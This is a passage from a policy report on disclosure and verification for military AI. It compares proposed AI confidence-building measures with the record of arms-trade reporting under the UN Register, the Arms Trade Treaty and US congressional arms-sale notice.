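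Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same zone, since military and civilian systems look alike and both will be everywhere. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, disagree about one important case, a state project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field). They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy, so other states could verify an agreement not to attempt it. A project that size would be hard to hide, but the companies best placed to carry it out also sell AI to the public and might use the same buildings and chips for both. Their argument also has little bearing on ordinary military AI. Software that ranks targets can be built without a giant project, and an outsider could easily mistake it for a program that ranks insurance claims.

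Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage how others use such technologies instead of trying to limit what others possess. States can observe an attack, but only after the damage is done. A disclosure scheme could let them observe use more safely by borrowing the Vienna Document's demonstrations of new weapons. An army would run its munition on a test range, where foreign officers would place trucks and dummies in front of it and see what it attacked. The officers would learn nothing about the code, and they would have no assurance that the army had shown them its normal version or that the munition would behave the same way in fog.

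### What outsiders could check about military AI

Several kinds of evidence could support or contradict a declaration about military AI. For each, the table lists what people have already done and what nobody has yet shown to work.

| Evidence | What people have already done | What nobody has shown to work |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Locate large sites from satellite images and permits | Establish from outside what the computers are doing |
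| AI chips | Propose ways for chips to record training | A secure system that rival states accept |
| Contracts and budgets | Find arms transfers that a government's own report omitted | A complete list of AI programmes |
| Test records | Review them inside a ministry | Confirm them abroad without exposing weaknesses |
| Wreckage | Identify a weapon's parts and their makers | Prove whether a person approved a given attack |
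| Audits | National auditors review defence programmes | An international auditor with access to secret software |
| Whistleblowers | Reveal systems and how officers use them | Regular or complete coverage |

Data centres and chips have attracted the most technical work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether states could verify compliance with rules on training large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. It builds on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit that chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were helping to train. An inspector could later check whether the developer's declared training run would have produced that snapshot. In principle, the inspector could do this without taking the model away.

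Baker is fairly optimistic about inspecting data centres. He estimates that it would cost little or no more than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. But his optimism depends on research into inspection methods that are secure, affordable and able to protect the user's secrets. He also wants states to start with a limited system and expand it, because the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones.

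The nuclear record partly supports this approach. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type that states have widely used, although these systems faced only a few serious attempts at cheating. Earlier systems did worse. Early inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. A scheme that checked only the AI systems on a government's list would likewise miss any that the government left off.

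Intelligence agencies now help nuclear inspectors find undeclared sites, and about 300 sensor stations around the world can detect the tremors, sound and gas from nuclear tests. An army can start using new targeting software without producing any such signals. Even perfect monitoring of chips would mainly show who had trained a large model. That could help check a country's declaration that it had trained no model above a certain size, but it would not show whether an officer approves each strike, and it would miss the small models that fit on a drone.

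Checking reports against contracts and budgets is a more proven method. SIPRI found the missing American deliveries largely by reading what other American offices had published. The same method could work on AI, because a ministry that leaves a system off its international report may still need to ask parliament for the money or advertise for a supplier. The declaring government controls these documents too, but it writes them for other readers, and keeping a false account consistent across all of them takes effort. The method fails where budgets are secret, as much of China's is.

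Test records would be more informative, and more dangerous to share. A ministry could avoid this danger by giving other states a cryptographic hash of the software it tested, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, and nobody can work backwards from it to the software. If a dispute arose later, an inspector could compute the hash again to check that the army was still using the tested version. Software companies routinely use hashes to show that a download is genuine. No state is known to give rivals hashes of its weapons software, and a matching hash would prove only that the software was the same, not that the tests were good.

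Wreckage gives investigators evidence that the declaring government no longer controls. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U carried an Nvidia computing module powerful enough to recognise targets by itself. If Russia had declared that it had no such weapons, the module would have cast serious doubt on the declaration. But a chip shows only what a drone could do. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. Nobody has publicly established whether one of them ever chose a human target on its own. Investigators also get wreckage only after someone has used the weapon.

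Auditors can examine systems that haven't been deployed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects in 2022 and recommended a better process for compiling it. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 it told the department to find a way to measure progress on a network meant to link sensors and commanders across all the services. Such an auditor can publish its general conclusions and keep the details secret. Foreign governments might reasonably doubt the conclusions of a rival's own auditor, though an auditor that regularly criticises its government in public would be more credible. The Pentagon's trouble compiling its own inventory also suggests that false declarations will often be honest mistakes by ministries that don't know what they have.

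Insiders have revealed things that no document would contain. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that officers using a targeting system called Lavender had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. Israel's army disputed the account. A government could truthfully declare that a person approves every strike even if each approval took 20 seconds, and neither a satellite nor a chip would reveal how short the review was.

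Disclosures by insiders are unpredictable. Inspectors in Iraq learned about much of the country's hidden weapons work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 following a family quarrel. A state could make these disclosures depend less on luck by letting soldiers and contractors report a false declaration to a legislative committee or an inspector general without losing their jobs or going to prison. That would work best in countries where the committee is independent of the ministry, but outsiders already have the most information about those countries.

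## What reports are used for and what they change

Even a complete and accurate report changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. The Register's founders expected governments to read the entries, notice a worrying build-up and raise it before it led to war. But the best-documented use of an entry came after Somali pirates hijacked a ship carrying tanks.

### The *Faina* and Kenya's tanks

On 25 September 2008, pirates captured the MV *Faina* on its way from Ukraine to Mombasa, Kenya's main port. The ship was carrying 33 T-72 tanks, ammunition, artillery and light weapons. Kenya and Ukraine insisted that the cargo was for Kenya's own forces. According to Holtom (2011), in *The Risk of Diversion of Ukrainian Arms Exports in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the US Navy, the BBC and Andrew Mwangura, who spoke for a seafarers' group, said it was going to Southern Sudan, then a self-governing region run by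 former rebels. The region became independent in 2011.

Ukraine had recently reported to the Register that it exported 77 T-72 tanks to Kenya in 2007, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Pirated Ship and the Veiled International Arms Trade* (2008) pointed out. Kenya had filed a nil return, reporting no imports for that year, within a day of the hijacking. Journalists at Kenya's Sunday Nation compared the two reports in *Report reveals arms imports* and also found 40,000 automatic rifles and submachine guns in Ukraine's figures. A government spokesman refused to discuss weapons purchases with the media, but said any purchases would appear in Kenya's report the following year.

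Ukraine's entry did not cover the *Faina*'s own cargo, which sailed in 2008, and it named Kenya as the recipient, so a reader relying on it alone would have learned nothing about Sudan. But the entry conflicted with Kenya's nil return, so either that return was false or the 77 tanks belonged to somebody else.

The evidence about where the tanks went came from other sources. *Whither M/V Faina's Tanks?* (2008), a secret cable that the US Embassy in Nairobi sent on 2 October and that later leaked, called their destination "a poorly kept secret". American intelligence reports going back to November 2007 had described Kenya's defence ministry helping to move Ukrainian arms by rail from Mombasa to Uganda and on to Southern Sudan. In February 2008 Kenya had "seized" one shipment of tanks and then let it continue. Mwangura had said much the same in public. He told people that Kenyan officials had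 warned him to stop, and police arrested him on 1 October.

Analysts at Jane's Defence Weekly later used satellite images to follow tanks north from Mombasa. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, they did not claim to have proved that the *Faina*'s own tanks reached Southern Sudan. Citing other leaked cables, the New York Times reported in 2010 that American officials had shown satellite images to the Ukrainian government in 2009 after it denied the diversion.

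The affair caused debate in Kenya. The head of the parliamentary defence committee planned to summon the defence minister and his predecessor, and wanted investigators to visit Ukraine, according to an Economist article reposted by Kenyawatch (2008). Kenya was also one of seven governments sponsoring the UN resolution on a future arms trade treaty, and the Institute for Security Studies warned that the affair would damage its credibility. The shipment was hard to reconcile with the peace agreement between north and south Sudan that Kenya had helped to negotiate, though it did not break the UN embargo on Sudan, which applied only to Darfur.

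The debate does not seem to have stopped the tank shipment. The *Faina* docked in Mombasa in February 2009, apparently with its cargo still aboard. The embarrassment also did not improve reporting for long. According to SIPRI, no state in sub-Saharan Africa had reported its 2010 transfers to the Register by early November 2011.

Holtom and colleagues credit Ukraine's entry with enabling a public debate about Kenya's arms dealings, which seems fair because the entry gave journalists an official number that Kenya could not dismiss as a rumour. But they probably would not have looked for it if pirates had not seized that ship. It was also unusually lucky that Kenya had filed a nil return. Most deliveries to the region that exporters reported for 2005 to 2009 went to states that had filed nothing, so those states had no return that could conflict with their other statements.

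### Early warning and quiet consultations

Holtom and colleagues say that governments, which they do not name, also used Ukraine's entry in confidential talks with each other. They add that such talks usually stay secret. States have been reporting to the Register since the early 1990s, but other published cases of an entry leading one government to question another are very hard to find.

Consultations may be more common than the few examples suggest, because a diplomat who gets a satisfactory explanation has no reason to announce it, and the press doesn't report build-ups that didn't happen. But with so few examples, nobody can show that consultations have a record of success. Holtom had advised several of the expert groups that review the Register, so he was well placed to know of good examples if there were many.

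The Register seems best suited to a slow build-up with many suppliers, like Iraq's in the 1980s. If the Register had existed then, anyone could have added up the deliveries year by year and seen the total long before the invasion of Kuwait. It is less useful when events move quickly. American intelligence knew about the tanks passing through Kenya months before Ukraine's report was due.

The Register also lacks a procedure for asking questions. Under the Vienna Document, Ukraine could formally demand that Russia explain its troop movements in February 2022. A state worried by a Register entry has to raise it through ordinary diplomacy and has no agreed definition of an excessive build-up to cite. Since 2022, ATT members have had a private forum for exchanging information on diverted weapons, but it covers only what they choose to share.

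### Does transparency change who buys and sells?

There is little statistical evidence on whether reporting changes arms purchases or exports, and the nearest studies examine related questions, such as which countries report. James Lebovic, in *Democracies and Transparency* (2006), analysed reports to the Register for 1992 to 2001 and found that democracies were more likely to report. So if countries that report turn out to buy fewer weapons, the reason may be that they were more peaceful or more open to begin with.

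Jennifer Erickson's *Dangerous Trade* (2015) comes closer. It combines statistics on major suppliers' exports since the early 1980s with case studies of individual governments. Suppliers that had promised to consider human rights did not consistently sell less to abusive governments. In the case studies, governments became more careful when they feared a scandal at home. This fits the idea that transparency works through domestic politics, because scandals are easier to start where parliament and the press can get export figures. But the book's statistics did not test the effect of reporting itself.

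A better test of whether reporting restrains sales would be hard to design. The UN asked all its members to report at the same time, so there are no unasked countries to compare them with. States joined the ATT in different years, which gives researchers more to compare, but the governments that joined early were mostly those that already supported export controls. The data also omit any sale that a minister turned down because it would look bad in the annual report. Reporting may restrain some sales, but nobody has measured how many.

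### What happens to a state that does not report

An ATT member that fails to report faces no penalty. Members can take a dispute to arbitration under the treaty only if both agree, and none is known to have done so over a missing report. Under the members' financial rules, a state can lose its vote if it falls two years behind on its contributions, but not for failing to report.

At the yearly conference, the secretariat presents the reporting figures and lists the states that have submitted reports. The members' working group on reporting then discusses obstacles, guidance and offers of help, and the conference usually records its concern about the low reporting rate. States that have missed reports do not have to explain why during any of this.

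Recent ideas for improving reporting are no harsher. Participants at Wilton Park in January 2026 discussed studying the obstacles states face and having regional training workshops report back to the treaty's main meetings. One suggestion was to present reporting as a way for governments to build better national systems "rather than as purely an exercise in accountability".

One argument for this gentle approach is that most of the states that have never reported are small or poor, and they might leave a treaty that punished them. But it also applies to France, which missed its deadlines despite having plenty of staff. Members could adopt a milder penalty that exempts countries that ask for help, such as barring a state from holding office in the treaty's bodies until it has either reported or requested assistance.

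### Notice before a sale

An annual report usually appears after the weapons have arrived, when it is too late for objections to stop the transfer. The United States also requires advance notice of large foreign arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive must notify Congress before the US government makes a formal offer to the buyer or, if a company is the seller, before the State Department issues the export licence.

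The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the current thresholds. The shorter period applies to NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand.

| What is for sale | Threshold for most countries (30 days' notice) | Threshold for close allies (15 days' notice) |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defence articles or services | $50 million | $100 million |
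| Design and construction, in government sales | $200 million | $300 million |
| Certain firearms, in commercial sales | $1 million | $1 million |

The real negotiation often happens before the formal notice. The State Department normally informs the two foreign affairs committees privately 20 to 40 days ahead, and members can ask questions and place a hold on the sale. The department generally waits until they lift the hold, though the law does not require this. The Trump administration had bypassed holds twice by the time the Stimson Center published *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* in 2025.

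Formal notices become public when the Senate prints them in the Congressional Record. Some have a classified annex, so the public can learn about the sale without seeing the most sensitive details.

The president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The Trump administration did this in 2019 for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, and the Biden administration did so for Ukraine and Israel. In March 2026 the Trump administration did it again for Israel, the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait, and congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces another waiver from May, covering five countries in the Middle East. The president must still send Congress a notice with a detailed justification, so Congress learns about the sale, but too late to stop it before the government commits itself.

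Thresholds leave another gap. Between 2017 and 2020, the State Department approved more than 4,211 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that were too small to require notice, according to inspectors' figures cited by the Stimson Center. They were worth about $11 billion in total, an average of $2.6 million each. A House bill introduced in 2025 would raise many of the thresholds, including one from $50 million to $83 million.

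### Has Congress ever blocked a sale?

Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has never stopped one this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 127 such resolutions since 1974. Only one became law, in 1985, leading President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale normally need two-thirds of both houses. When Congress passed three resolutions against the emergency sales of 2019, President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

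The votes still put senators on record. In April 2026 the Senate rejected an attempt to block bulldozers for Israel by 59 votes to 40 and an attempt to block 12,000 bombs by 63 to 36, according to Roll Call's *Sanders' effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). Similar attempts in 2024 never won more than 19 votes.

Counting blocked sales also leaves out those that changed or lapsed after Congress objected. In 1986 both houses voted to stop a package of missiles for Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles (200 launchers and 600 reloads) from the package, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2016 Congress objected to subsidising eight F-16s for Pakistan. The State Department told Pakistan to pay for the aircraft itself, and the offer lapsed. The Congressional Research Service concludes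 that opposition has changed the timing and contents of some sales and may have discouraged presidents from proposing others.

This is much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the Register's history. The difference probably has more to do with the timing and audience of the information than with the amount. A notice reaches people with power over the government before the decision is final, and they know exactly how long they have to object.

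The American law has one rule that would suit military AI particularly well. If the government upgrades a weapon beyond the capability described in its original notice to Congress, it must report and justify the upgrade at least 45 days before delivery. This requirement lasts for ten years after the notice. The rule covers changes in what a weapon can do, which a yearly count of weapons cannot show. But it applies only to upgrades made before delivery, so a software update that let munitions already in service attack people as well as vehicles would need a separate rule.

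The act covers sales to foreigners, so it does not give Congress advance notice of the AI that American forces build or buy. Congress receives a yearly list of autonomous weapons, but only after senior officials have approved them.

### A court with access to the files

Courts can force a government to reveal more than it would put in any report. In 2016 the Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged the government's decision to keep licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. The dispute was about how ministers had judged the risk that Saudi forces would use the weapons to break the laws of war. Nobody disputed that the exports had continued, because Britain publishes its licensing decisions by country.

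To answer that, the judges needed internal records, including a defence ministry database of alleged unlawful air strikes and correspondence in which the head of the export control office had written that his instinct was to suspend sales. The judges heard some of the evidence in secret, with security-cleared lawyers representing the campaigners' interests. The campaigners lost in 2017 but won on one point in the Court of Appeal in June 2019. The court ruled that the government could not rationally assess the future risk without trying to decide whether past strikes had been unlawful, which it had not done.

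The government had to retake the decisions and promised not to issue new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen until it had done so. That September it apologised to the court for issuing some anyway. In July 2020 it resumed licensing after concluding that any violations had been isolated incidents. A second challenge failed in 2023.

The ruling held up new licences for about a year, which is more than any ATT report is known to have done. It depended on a legal standard that the government had to meet and on officials having written down their reasons. The public figures could also matter in court only if somebody had the legal right to bring a case. An annual ATT report contains neither the risk assessment nor the officials' reasons.

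### Who would act on disclosures about military AI

Different readers could do different things with information about military AI, and they would need it at different times.

| Reader | What they could do | What they would need to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Ask for an explanation, or adjust their own forces | Which weapons attack without approval, and roughly how many | Before deployment, or soon after a major change |
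| Legislatures | Question officials, attach conditions or cut funds | Planned approvals, waivers, test results and upgrades | Before approval or funding |
| Courts | Order the government to reconsider, or award damages | Who made a decision, on what evidence and under which rules | After the decision, while the records still exist |
| Investors | Press a company to change, or sell its shares | The company, its military customer and the product | When the company signs or changes a contract |
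| The public | Campaign, protest and vote | What the system does and who is responsible for it | Before the armed forces come to depend on it |

A yearly form could serve rival states and the public reasonably well, as long as it describes functions as well as numbers. Rivals would also need a way to ask questions between reports, for example if a neighbour's drones suddenly behave differently near the border and the next report isn't due until May.

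Legislatures can do the most with early information because they control the money. But they tend to have little time, and few members have the technical knowledge to judge a test report. In the American system, each notice covers a single arms sale, which one senator can decide to oppose. If a ministry instead sent hundreds of pages of AI documents once a year, it would disclose more, but legislators might ask fewer questions.

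Courts would often struggle to find a legal rule to apply. British law had criteria for arms exports, and the judges could ask whether ministers had applied them properly. Few countries have comparable criteria for choosing targeting software, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess decisions in war. Disclosure could still help the family of someone killed by mistake if it showed which system the army had used and who was responsible for approving its targets.

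Investors need to know the manufacturer's name, which the Register does not collect. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, can exclude companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violations of international law. In 2022 it excluded a Chinese and an Indian company over weapons for Myanmar. To make a similar decision about AI, an investor would need to know which company supplied the system and to whom. Exclusion would have less effect on a company that does not need outside shareholders' money.

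The public's use of reports is the hardest to predict. Most people will never open a weapons database, but Kenya's debate in 2008 began with a few reporters who did. The benefit of publishing may therefore come from a few specialists, whose work the rest of the public hears about only when something goes wrong.

### Could disclosure speed up an arms race?

Some readers might react to a report in a way that makes everyone less safe. Suppose a government reports that it has fielded 5,000 drones that attack without an operator's approval, and its neighbour has none. The neighbour's generals can use the report to ask their finance ministry for 5,000 of their own, and they may want to skip some of the testing to catch up.

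*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much caution to take, and the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can take only about as much caution as the size of its lead without losing, so in a close race it takes very little. The danger in the model therefore increases with how much the teams know. But this result depends on the winner taking everything. An army that is first with better targeting software gains an advantage, but its rivals can still defend themselves and catch up.

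The usual reply is that secrecy can be worse, because military planners who don't know what a rival has tend to assume it has a lot. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had meanwhile expanded its own missile programmes, partly in response to the mistaken belief that it was falling behind.

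That episode also offers some support to the other side. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the overestimate by boasting about how fast his factories made missiles. The boasts alarmed the Americans, and Soviet secrecy kept them from finding out that the boasts were false.

Whether disclosure calms a rival depends largely on what the rival already believes, because an honest report reassures a government that had feared worse and alarms one that had expected less. A weak government would calm its rivals by admitting how little it has, but it may fear an attack if it does. A strong government may be happy to show off its best weapons as a deterrent. If reporting is voluntary, strong governments are therefore more likely to report than weak ones.

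Requiring governments to fill in the same form every year would limit this choice, because they could not report only their successes. The content of the form matters too. Disclosing the number and range of autonomous drones could encourage a neighbour to buy more. Disclosing that a person must approve each attack is less likely to do so, and it could ease the fear that a machine will start shooting by itself. AI companies also publish much about what their newest models can do, so rivals already know roughly what is possible. They mostly lack information about how armed forces use AI.

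None of this helps if the rival thinks the report is a lie. A government that expects deception may read a modest declaration as a sign that the real programme is hidden, and plan for the worst anyway.

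## Proposals for military AI disclosure, compared with the arms record

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to tell one another more about their military AI. The best known are confidence-building measures, which a government could usually join or leave without breaking any law. Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which obliges members to list the arms they trade, these measures would not oblige governments to list the AI their armed forces use.

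Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons, proposed a compulsory scheme in 2013. States would have to record each attack by a remotely controlled weapon, including what the operator saw and did, and give a treaty body a cryptographic hash of the record. The body could later ask for some of the records and check them against the hashes. These checks would test whether a person had been in control, but the scheme depends on a ban that the United States and Russia oppose.

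### What the voluntary proposals involve

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *AI and International Stability* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worry that armed forces will skip tests to field AI before their rivals do. To discourage this, governments could publish how they test military AI without giving the results for particular systems. Similarly, the United States already encourages other countries to conduct strict legal reviews of weapons but does not share its own.

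Horowitz and Scharre also worry that an autonomous ship or drone will act in a disputed area in ways its commanders never intended. They suggest an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships would behave near each other. Governments would set similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft, tell one another about deployments to disputed areas and perhaps keep a hotline for incidents. They could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, although a rival would believe the markings only if governments had good reasons to be truthful.

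*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collects proposals that give companies a larger role. They come from a workshop on general-purpose models hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. One proposal was for developers to publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red-team tests. Another was a shared database of security incidents involving these models. The participants could not settle what would count as an incident, or why anyone would disclose one.

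In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Nicolò Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE, suggests building on measures that European armies already know. Governments would voluntarily include AI when they exchange defence plans, explain military incidents and demonstrate new weapons.

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) draws on civilian law instead. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk, from those it bans to those it leaves to voluntary codes, and requires developers of high-risk systems to document their tests. The Act exempts purely military AI, but Romansky thinks governments could sort military uses in a similar way. She also wants an international body, probably without the power to punish anyone, that would gather expertise at first and might later help with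 audits.

Tiers could help decide how much a government has to report. A weapon that selects its own targets might need a full entry, while payroll software might need none. But Romansky's proposal leaves out much of what makes companies obey the Act, such as fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for using AI in a way that the Act bans. The European AI Board, her model for the international body, mainly advises and coordinates the authorities that enforce the law. Without penalties, the new body would have about as much power over governments as the ATT secretariat.

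### What governments said they would accept

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, mapped the security risks of AI in 2023 and then asked governments how they might address them. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a UNIDIR report with the same title as the Berkeley one, describes a closed workshop in May 2024. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored possible measures from 1 to 4 on both political acceptability and expected impact. The table shows some of the average scores.

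| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay to train other countries' weapon reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
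| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates most readily accepted a promise to write a strategy. Like the ATT's initial report, a strategy describes a government's policy without revealing what its forces have. The delegates were noticeably less supportive of publishing how their states review weapons, even though UNIDIR's suggestion covered only the general method and protected all sensitive information. UNIDIR did not ask them about publishing a list of systems, which would presumably have scored even lower.

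The low score for an expert group is a bad sign for anyone hoping to repeat the Register's history, which depended on such groups. Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating other talks or lacked the staff to attend, both familiar complaints from arms reporting. Some delegates gave the idea high scores, though, and opposition may have softened since 2024, given the October 2026 vote for a structured dialogue on military AI.

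These scores reflect the views of a selected group, and Puscas warns that a larger one might have answered differently. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 probably mean little.

### Reviews and incidents in the draft text

Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have written some rules on reviews and incidents that states might actually adopt. The rules appear in their December 2025 working draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

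Under the draft, states should review the legality of such a weapon, much as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties. They should also review any change that significantly affects how an existing weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. That would cover the software update in the earlier loitering munitions example. But the draft only encourages the "voluntary exchange of relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A government could explain how it conducts these reviews without disclosing which weapons its lawyers examined or what they concluded.

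The clause on incidents is stricter. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. But these reports stay inside the state, so the draft would create much of the paperwork that a disclosure scheme needs without giving other governments the right to see it.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its wording on legal reviews seems to be firmer. In the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, Turkey lists the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must", where the December draft had "should". Turkey then gave its own reading of the word. "Must" only reflects obligations that a state already has, it said, and Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. On that reading the paragraph adds nothing for Turkey, or for India, Israel and the United States, which are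 also outside the protocol. (The United States reviews its weapons anyway, under its own policy.)

The report's description of an autonomous weapon may be more useful for disclosure than its clauses on sharing information. According to the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the description depends on what a system can do. The group considered basing it on a system's purpose or primary function but decided against this. A government therefore couldn't leave a weapon out by arguing that autonomous attack was only a secondary mode. A weapon that attacks a particular formation its operators have chosen may fall outside the description, but one that chooses its own targets from a category, such as vehicles, falls inside it.

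An AI register could use this description, which China, Russia and the United States have all accepted, at least as a working text.

At a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that the report had lost "important paragraphs" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria did not specify which.

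The experts must now turn these elements into an instrument whose legal status is still undecided. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in November's decision. The states will also work by consensus, so any one of them can block a clause on reporting.

### Why governments object

Turkey, which exports armed drones, also recorded a commercial objection in September. It said the report should not be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", or as limiting legitimate research and industrial work.

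Taken literally, this excludes very little that a useful disclosure scheme would need. A government can report that a munition attacks people without an operator's approval and still keep all of the munition's code secret. Turkey's other objection is much broader. Turkey does not want the report to create new legal obligations or the experts' work to become a step towards a binding instrument. That would rule out compulsory reporting of any kind, even a one-line nil return.

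Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. A reporting duty would not restrict any weapon, so Russia could in principle accept such a duty. It already supports the Register, although reporting to it is voluntary.

Some supporters of a treaty are suspicious of voluntary measures too. Puscas notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and several other states have warned that confidence-building measures must not replace binding rules. Pakistan says such measures make sense only alongside binding rules. Britain took nearly the opposite view in 2023, arguing that a binding instrument could not adequately provide these measures and that states would still need them even if they agreed on such an instrument.

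The governments that most want regulation may not support voluntary disclosure, because they suspect it is a substitute for regulation. A treaty that required reporting would reassure them, but Turkey, Russia and the United States would oppose it.

### Five questions for each proposal

The table puts the same questions to each proposal. "Nobody" in the second column means that participation would be voluntary.

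| Proposal | Who is bound | What is reported | Where the data come from | Who sees them | How anyone checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS: openness about testing | Nobody | How governments test military AI | Defence ministries | The public | No check |
| CNAS: incidents agreement | Signatories, perhaps legally | Deployments to disputed areas, and incidents | Armed forces | Other signatories | Both sides can watch what a system does |
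| UNIDIR's list | Nobody | Strategies, review methods, lessons from testing | Governments | Mostly the public | No check |
| Miotto | Nobody | Plans, budgets, new weapons, incidents | Defence ministries | OSCE states | Questions and demonstrations |
| Shoker and colleagues: system cards | Nobody | A model's uses, limits and test results | Developers' own tests | The public | Joint red-team tests |
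| Romansky | Nobody | Risks, and how developers tested for them | Governments and developers | An international body | Perhaps audits, later |
| Draft text of December 2025 | States, if the instrument becomes binding | Review practices, by choice | Governments | Other states | No outside check |
| Gubrud and Altmann | Treaty members | A record of each attack | Weapon control systems | A treaty body | Hashes and a sample of records |

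The voluntary Register covers more of the arms trade than the ATT, so voluntary participation is less of a handicap than it looks. The lack of a standard form is a bigger problem. If governments publish whatever they like about testing, readers can't compare countries or tell a country that has no military AI from one that hasn't reported it.

### Adding AI to the Vienna Document

Miotto's proposal compares well with the arms record, mainly because it does not depend on anything crossing a border. OSCE states already tell one another what major equipment they plan to buy and share budget estimates for up to five years ahead. Under his proposal, they would also report their military AI spending and research, the AI-equipped weapons they plan to buy, and any new doctrine for using them. A self-steering tank would be reported whether the army had imported it or built it at home.

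Unlike the Register, the document lets any participating state ask another to clarify its defence plans, and senior officers discuss doctrine at a regular seminar.

Two more of Miotto's suggestions deal with events that can't wait for a yearly report. If an AI-guided drone drifted into a neighbour's airspace, the neighbour could ask for an explanation through an existing contact point for military incidents. Governments would also store details of such incidents, including the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong, on a secure network they already use for other military data. When an army introduced a new type of AI-equipped weapon, it would demonstrate it to the other states without revealing its software.

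Miotto chose these measures because he thinks governments will tolerate them. He expects governments to refuse anything that exposes software, partly because no army wants to publish its weaknesses and partly because experts still disagree about how to test such systems. He argues that a neighbouring state may care less about how well a drone's software works than about why the drone is at the border. The OSCE's members have also agreed on measures for an intangible technology before. Between 2013 and 2016 they adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities.

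Using existing channels is another advantage. Officials who already prepare a defence planning report could add a section on AI, much as officials who fill in the ATT form can tick a box to share it with the Register.

But few states have given figures in the Vienna Document's exchange on holdings and procurement, Russia has stopped supplying data, and China does not belong to the OSCE. Miotto thinks a formal amendment is unlikely soon, so he proposes voluntary steps. At first these would mostly inform countries that already trust one another, although he hopes states outside the OSCE will copy them.

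The proposal also covers only AI in equipment that the Vienna Document lists, such as tanks and combat aircraft, so it leaves out warships and may leave out small loitering munitions. Targeting software that runs on a headquarters server would appear only if a government chose to mention it under doctrine or budgets. The proposal requires a demonstration for a new type of weapon but not for a software update to an old one. Governments could close this gap by also demonstrating any weapon that gains a new function affecting its choice of targets.

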